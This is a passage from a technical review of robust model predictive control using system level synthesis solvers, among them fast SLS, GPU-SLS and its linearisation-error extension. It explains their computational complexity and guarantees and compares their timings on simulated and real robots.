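2. With the plan fixed, it computes the feedback and, from that, the new margins.

The quadratic program also gives a *multiplier* for each limit, which measures how much the objective would fall if the limit were slightly looser. The second problem uses these multipliers as weights, so where the plan reaches a limit, the feedback more strongly counteracts disturbances that push the system toward it.

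For fixed multipliers, the responses to different disturbances don't affect each other. For each disturbance time, the solver looks for the feedback that minimises a weighted sum of the squared later responses. This is a standard problem called the *linear quadratic regulator*, and a *Riccati recursion* solves it by working backwards from the end of the plan. Without cross terms between state and input, the recursion is

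K_k = −(R + BᵀS_k₊₁B)⁻¹BᵀS_k₊₁A
S_k = Q + AᵀS_k₊₁(A + BK_k),

where Q and R are the weights on the state and input responses, and S_k measures the cost that a deviation at step k will cause from then on.

At the last step of the system x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w, weights of 1 on the state and input responses give a gain of −1.1/2 = −0.55. If the plan reaches a state limit and the multiplier raises the state weight to 10, the gain becomes −1.1 × 10/11 = −1. This is close to −1.1, the gain that cancels a deviation completely.

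A disturbance at step j affects only later steps, so its recursion has N − 1 − j steps. The total for all disturbances is

(N − 1) + (N − 2) + … + 1 = N(N − 1)/2,

or 190 steps for a horizon of 20 and 780 for a horizon of 40. Each step multiplies and inverts matrices, which takes work proportional to n_x³ + n_u³ for n_x states and n_u inputs. The work per iteration is therefore of order N²(n_x³ + n_u³), one power of N less than in Goulart's solver of 2008.

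Fang and Chou later gave the complexity of the same solver as order N rather than order N². Both figures are correct. The total work is proportional to N², but the recursions are independent, so N processor cores can each run one in parallel. The longest recursion has N − 1 steps, so the elapsed time is then proportional to N.

For linear systems, fast SLS converges to the same optimal plan as a general-purpose solver. The proof of convergence requires small disturbances and a starting point close to the solution. Every iteration produces a plan that satisfies the robust constraints, so the controller can use the latest one if time runs out before the method converges.

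Leeman and colleagues tested fast SLS on simulated chains of masses joined by springs. On a laptop, it was up to 1,000 times as fast as the commercial solvers Gurobi and Mosek on problems with long horizons and on problems with many states. With 50 states and 25 steps, it needed only a few iterations from the vast majority of 1,000 random starting points. The amount of computation still grows with the cube of the number of states, as it does in the commercial solvers.

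### Shifting the plan of a nonlinear system

Fast SLS can handle a nonlinear system by linearising it along the current plan, solving the linear problem and repeating. But this doesn't automatically guarantee recursive feasibility, because the proof for linear systems adds the planned feedback correction to the old plan. In a nonlinear system, the corrected path no longer follows the model exactly.

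Suppose x⁺ = x² + u, and the old plan goes from 0.5 to 0.25 with u = 0. The old plan computed its disturbance responses with the model's slope at 0.5, which is 1. A disturbance then moves the system to 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the new plan starts its nominal trajectory at 0.6, where the slope is 1.2, the old responses are not valid for the new trajectory.

Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger solve this problem by keeping the old nominal trajectory. They add a second trajectory, ψ, which is the deviation from the nominal one and follows the linear model around it. In the example, the nominal trajectory goes from 0.5 to 0.25, and ψ stays at 0.1 because the slope is 1. Their sum is 0.35, while the nonlinear model gives 0.36. The difference of 0.01 is linearisation error, which the old tube already allowed for. In general, the planner bounds this error by μτ², where μ measures the greatest curvature of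 the dynamics and τ is the largest deviation from the nominal trajectory. It optimises τ together with the plan and the feedback.

The nominal trajectory must end at the target, and the final tube must lie in a robust invariant set. Leeman and colleagues prove that under these conditions a feasible problem stays feasible at every later step and that the constraints hold for every allowed disturbance.

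They used the complete formulation only on a simulated cart-pole, with a ten-step horizon and a general-purpose solver that they describe as extremely slow. They estimated μ by sampling, so the theorem applies to this controller only if the samples included the point of greatest curvature.

The controller for a simulated rocket landing with 17 states solved a simplified problem, with μ set to zero, ψ fixed at zero and no terminal constraints, so the proof of recursive feasibility doesn't cover this controller. It ran one solver iteration every 50 milliseconds. The rocket landed upright within all its limits, while a controller with soft constraints violated several of them.

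With a horizon of 15 steps, an iteration took 19.7 milliseconds on a laptop. Solving the quadratic program for the nominal plan took 17.5 milliseconds, and optimising the feedback took only 1.0. Robustness therefore adds little to the computing time of ordinary MPC once the solver exploits the structure. But with 40 steps, an iteration took 134 milliseconds, almost three time steps. For a quadcopter with 12 states, an iteration took 4.1 milliseconds with 15 steps and 8.6 with 40. A processor hardened for use in space needed 2.8 seconds for a quadratic program with ten steps. Leeman and colleagues consider this fast enough for guidance if a simpler controller handles the fast corrections.

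### Processing the whole horizon in parallel

Even with one core per disturbance, each Riccati recursion must work through the horizon one step at a time. In April 2026, Fang and Chou removed this restriction with GPU-SLS, a solver for graphics processors. It uses a *parallel scan*, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs.

Suppose each step of a plan has the form x⁺ = ax + b. Two steps in a row have the same form, because

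a₂(a₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)x + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

One core can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4, and in the next round a core combines their results. Eight steps take three rounds, and 1,000 steps take ten. A second pass of similar length recovers the states in between. This works because the steps can be grouped in any way, as long as they stay in order. The solver can do the same for the Riccati recursion, which isn't a chain of such simple functions, by describing each stretch of the horizon by the lowest cost of getting from any state at its start to any state at its end. These descriptions can also be combined in pairs.

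Riccati recursions can't handle limits on states and inputs, so GPU-SLS uses the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM). ADMM solves the problem without the limits, moves any value that breaks a limit back to that limit, and adds a penalty that pulls the next solution toward the corrected values. It repeats these steps until the solution and the corrected values nearly match. Many rounds reuse matrix inverses from earlier rounds, which avoids most of their computation. However, the solution is less precise. In the solver benchmarks, Fang and Chou stop at a tolerance of 0.01, so a plan can slightly exceed a tightened limit.

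With enough cores, the time per iteration grows with log N·log² n_x + log² n_u. The table compares GPU-SLS with fast SLS on a simulated three-state car driving past an obstacle at constant speed.

| Horizon | Fast SLS | GPU-SLS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ms | 9 ms | 1.1 |
| 25 | 65 ms | 11 ms | 6 |
| 100 | 630 ms | 27 ms | 23 |
| 500 | 35.1 s | 198 ms | 177 |
| 1,000 | 189 s | 796 ms | 237 |

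The 237-fold speed-up that Fang and Chou report in their abstract therefore applies to a system with three states and a horizon of 1,000 steps. Their walking robot used a horizon of 25 steps, and at that length the speed-up in this test was about sixfold. The fast SLS times come from a desktop processor, so part of the difference is due to the hardware.

Between the last two rows, the computing time no longer grows logarithmically. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps multiplied the time by four, whereas logarithmic growth would have added about 11 percent. This would be expected if all the graphics card's cores were busy, because the time would then again grow with the total work, which is proportional to N². The 1,000-step plan has about 500,000 pairs of a disturbance and a later step, and the card has about 16,000 cores.

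### What ran on the robots

Fang and Chou tested GPU-SLS on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, with a model of 61 states and 12 inputs. In the first experiment, the robot walked between two obstacles using only the nominal planner, without tubes. It planned 25 time steps ahead, each 20 milliseconds long, and computing a plan took 16 milliseconds on average. In the second, the robot walked around an obstacle using the full robust controller, again acting 50 times a second, and stayed inside its tubes throughout. Fang and Chou report no average solve time for this run.

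The 75-state humanoid, a Unitree H1, walked only in simulation. Computing its robust plans took 22 milliseconds on average over 700 control steps.

Both robust controllers performed one solver iteration per control step, a common shortcut called *real-time iteration*. It relies on the next iteration to correct the remaining errors, so an individual plan may not fully satisfy the nonlinear problem.

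In the hardware experiment, Fang and Chou set the disturbance bound by hand, partly to cover errors in the motion-capture system and in the simulator used as the model. The bound allows disturbances only in the body's two horizontal coordinates, not in the joints or the contact forces. Its size is 0.02 in the main text but 0.2 in the appendix. The experiment shows that robust planning for a system with 61 states can run in real time, but it doesn't test whether the bound covers everything that can disturb a walking robot.

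In simulation, ordinary MPC for a six-state quadrotor hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs, while GPU-SLS hit none. Computing the feedback took about 3 percent of the total time, similar to the share in the rocket landing.

### Including the linearisation error

GPU-SLS computes its tubes from the linearised model and leaves out the linearisation error. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) extends the solver to include this error. The extended method, GPUSLS-LEO, computes a new bound around each planned state. A single curvature bound for the whole allowed region takes little computation to use, but it is often far too large near a particular plan.

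For dynamics given by formulas, the method bounds the second derivatives over a box that contains the tube. It tightens the bound by moving from the nominal state to the edge of the box one coordinate at a time. For example, the second derivative of x²y with respect to x is 2y. If y lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the maximum over the box is 3. But if x changes first, while y is still at its nominal value of 1, the derivative on that part of the path is 2.

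GPUSLS-LEO also uses the sign of the linearisation error. If the dynamics contain x² and x deviates from the plan by at most 0.1, this error lies between 0 and 0.01. A tube centred on the plan has to allow for errors from −0.01 to 0.01. GPUSLS-LEO shifts the centre by 0.005, so a half-width of 0.005 is enough.

If the model is a neural network, verification software computes two linear functions that bound the network's output from above and below over the box. Subtracting the network's linearisation from both gives bounds on the linearisation error.

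Because the tube and the error bounds depend on each other, the solver updates the plan, the feedback and the error bounds in turn. Fang and colleagues prove that if a plan satisfies all the resulting conditions at once, the tube contains every path of the nonlinear system over the horizon. A controller that stops after one iteration may not have found such a plan.

The effect of correcting for linearisation error depends on the system. For a simulated satellite with seven states, the correction widened the tube by only 4 percent, leaving it 20 percent narrower than a tube computed with a fixed global curvature bound. For a neural-network model of an object being pushed across a table, it roughly doubled the tube's width. All simulated paths stayed inside the wider tube, whereas some left the tube that GPU-SLS computed without the correction. Paths can therefore leave a tube that omits linearisation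 error, even when the disturbance bound is correct.

Optimising the feedback along the plan also produced narrower tubes than a contraction metric, which must hold everywhere. For a six-state quadrotor flying among obstacles, the tube's area in position was 91 percent smaller. The controller using the contraction metric had to take a longer route because its tube was wider.

The neural-network dynamics, the 168 states and the rate of 67 iterations per second mentioned in the paper's abstract come from three different systems. The satellite, which has seven states, took 15 milliseconds per iteration, or 67 iterations per second. The neural-network model has five states and took 762 milliseconds per iteration. The 168-state system consists of 14 simulated quadrotors linked by virtual springs, with dynamics given by formulas. The paper's breakdown of computing times includes a smaller version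 with eight quadrotors and 96 states, which took 88 milliseconds per iteration. More than half of that time was spent computing the error bounds, because the number of second derivatives grows quickly with the number of states.

Fang and colleagues do not account for the neural network's prediction error, so the guarantee holds for the real object only if the assumed disturbance bound covers that error.

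### Smaller processors and cameras

The GPU-SLS timings come from desktop and data-centre graphics cards, which are too large and use too much power for most drones. *Parallel-in-Time Nonlinear Optimal Control via GPU-native Sequential Convex Programming* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. The solver gives each time step its own copy of the state, solves all steps separately, and gradually makes neighbouring copies agree. It produced more than 100 plans per second when computing them in batches for quadrotors with 13 states. It was 4.1 times as fast as a parallel method on the same computer's ordinary processor and used 51 percent less energy.

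This approach avoids even the scans, but information moves only one time step per iteration. With 50 steps, a change at the end of the plan needs about 50 iterations to affect the first input. Zou and colleagues stop the iterations early to save time, so the planned states follow the model only approximately. They also use the solver for robust MPC, with a set of sampled scenarios that share the first input. Like a scenario tree, this set covers only the chosen disturbances.

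The methods so far assume that the controller can measure the full state. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) extend the Riccati approach to controllers that receive only data from a camera or other sensors. A second Riccati recursion handles the estimation, and the disturbance set includes a bound on the perception error. They calibrate this bound from data. They tested the method on a simulated humanoid with 59 states and partial measurements, and on a small wheeled robot that steered using its camera.

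### Timings and guarantees compared

None of the planners in the table learned its disturbance bound from data. The Gaussian process controller of Dubied and colleagues did, and took 51 milliseconds per iteration for a system with six states. A-SLS, which Srinivasan and colleagues built on the GPU solvers, learns uncertain parameters during operation but still needs an assumed bound on the noise. Fang and Chou say that an engineer could calibrate their bound from data so that it covers the true model error with high probability.

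The last two columns describe the version that each paper tested, and the times are for one solver iteration unless the table says otherwise.

| Controller and system | States | Solve time | Hardware | Disturbance bound | Linearisation error covered | Recursive feasibility proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024: chain of ten masses | 20 | shown only in a graph | laptop (Apple M1) | assumed | not needed (linear) | yes, with a suitable terminal set |
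| Leeman and colleagues, 2025: cart-pole, complete formulation | 4 | not reported | not reported | assumed | yes, if sampling found the greatest curvature | yes, on the same condition |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2025: rocket, simplified | 17 | 19.7 ms | laptop (Apple M1) | assumed | no | no |
| Fang and Chou: four-legged robot, real | 61 | not reported for the robust controller, which ran at 50 Hz | RTX 4070 Ti Super | set by hand | no | no |
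| Fang and Chou: humanoid, simulated | 75 | 22 ms per control step | RTX 4090 | set by hand | no | no |
| Fang and colleagues: satellite | 7 | 15 ms | RTX 4090 | assumed | yes | no |
| Fang and colleagues: pushed object, neural network | 5 | 762 ms | RTX 4090 | assumed, without the network's error | yes | no |
| Fang and colleagues: eight linked quadrotors | 96 | 88 ms | H200 | assumed | yes | no |
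| Fang and colleagues: fourteen linked quadrotors | 168 | not in the breakdown of times | H200 | assumed | yes | no |
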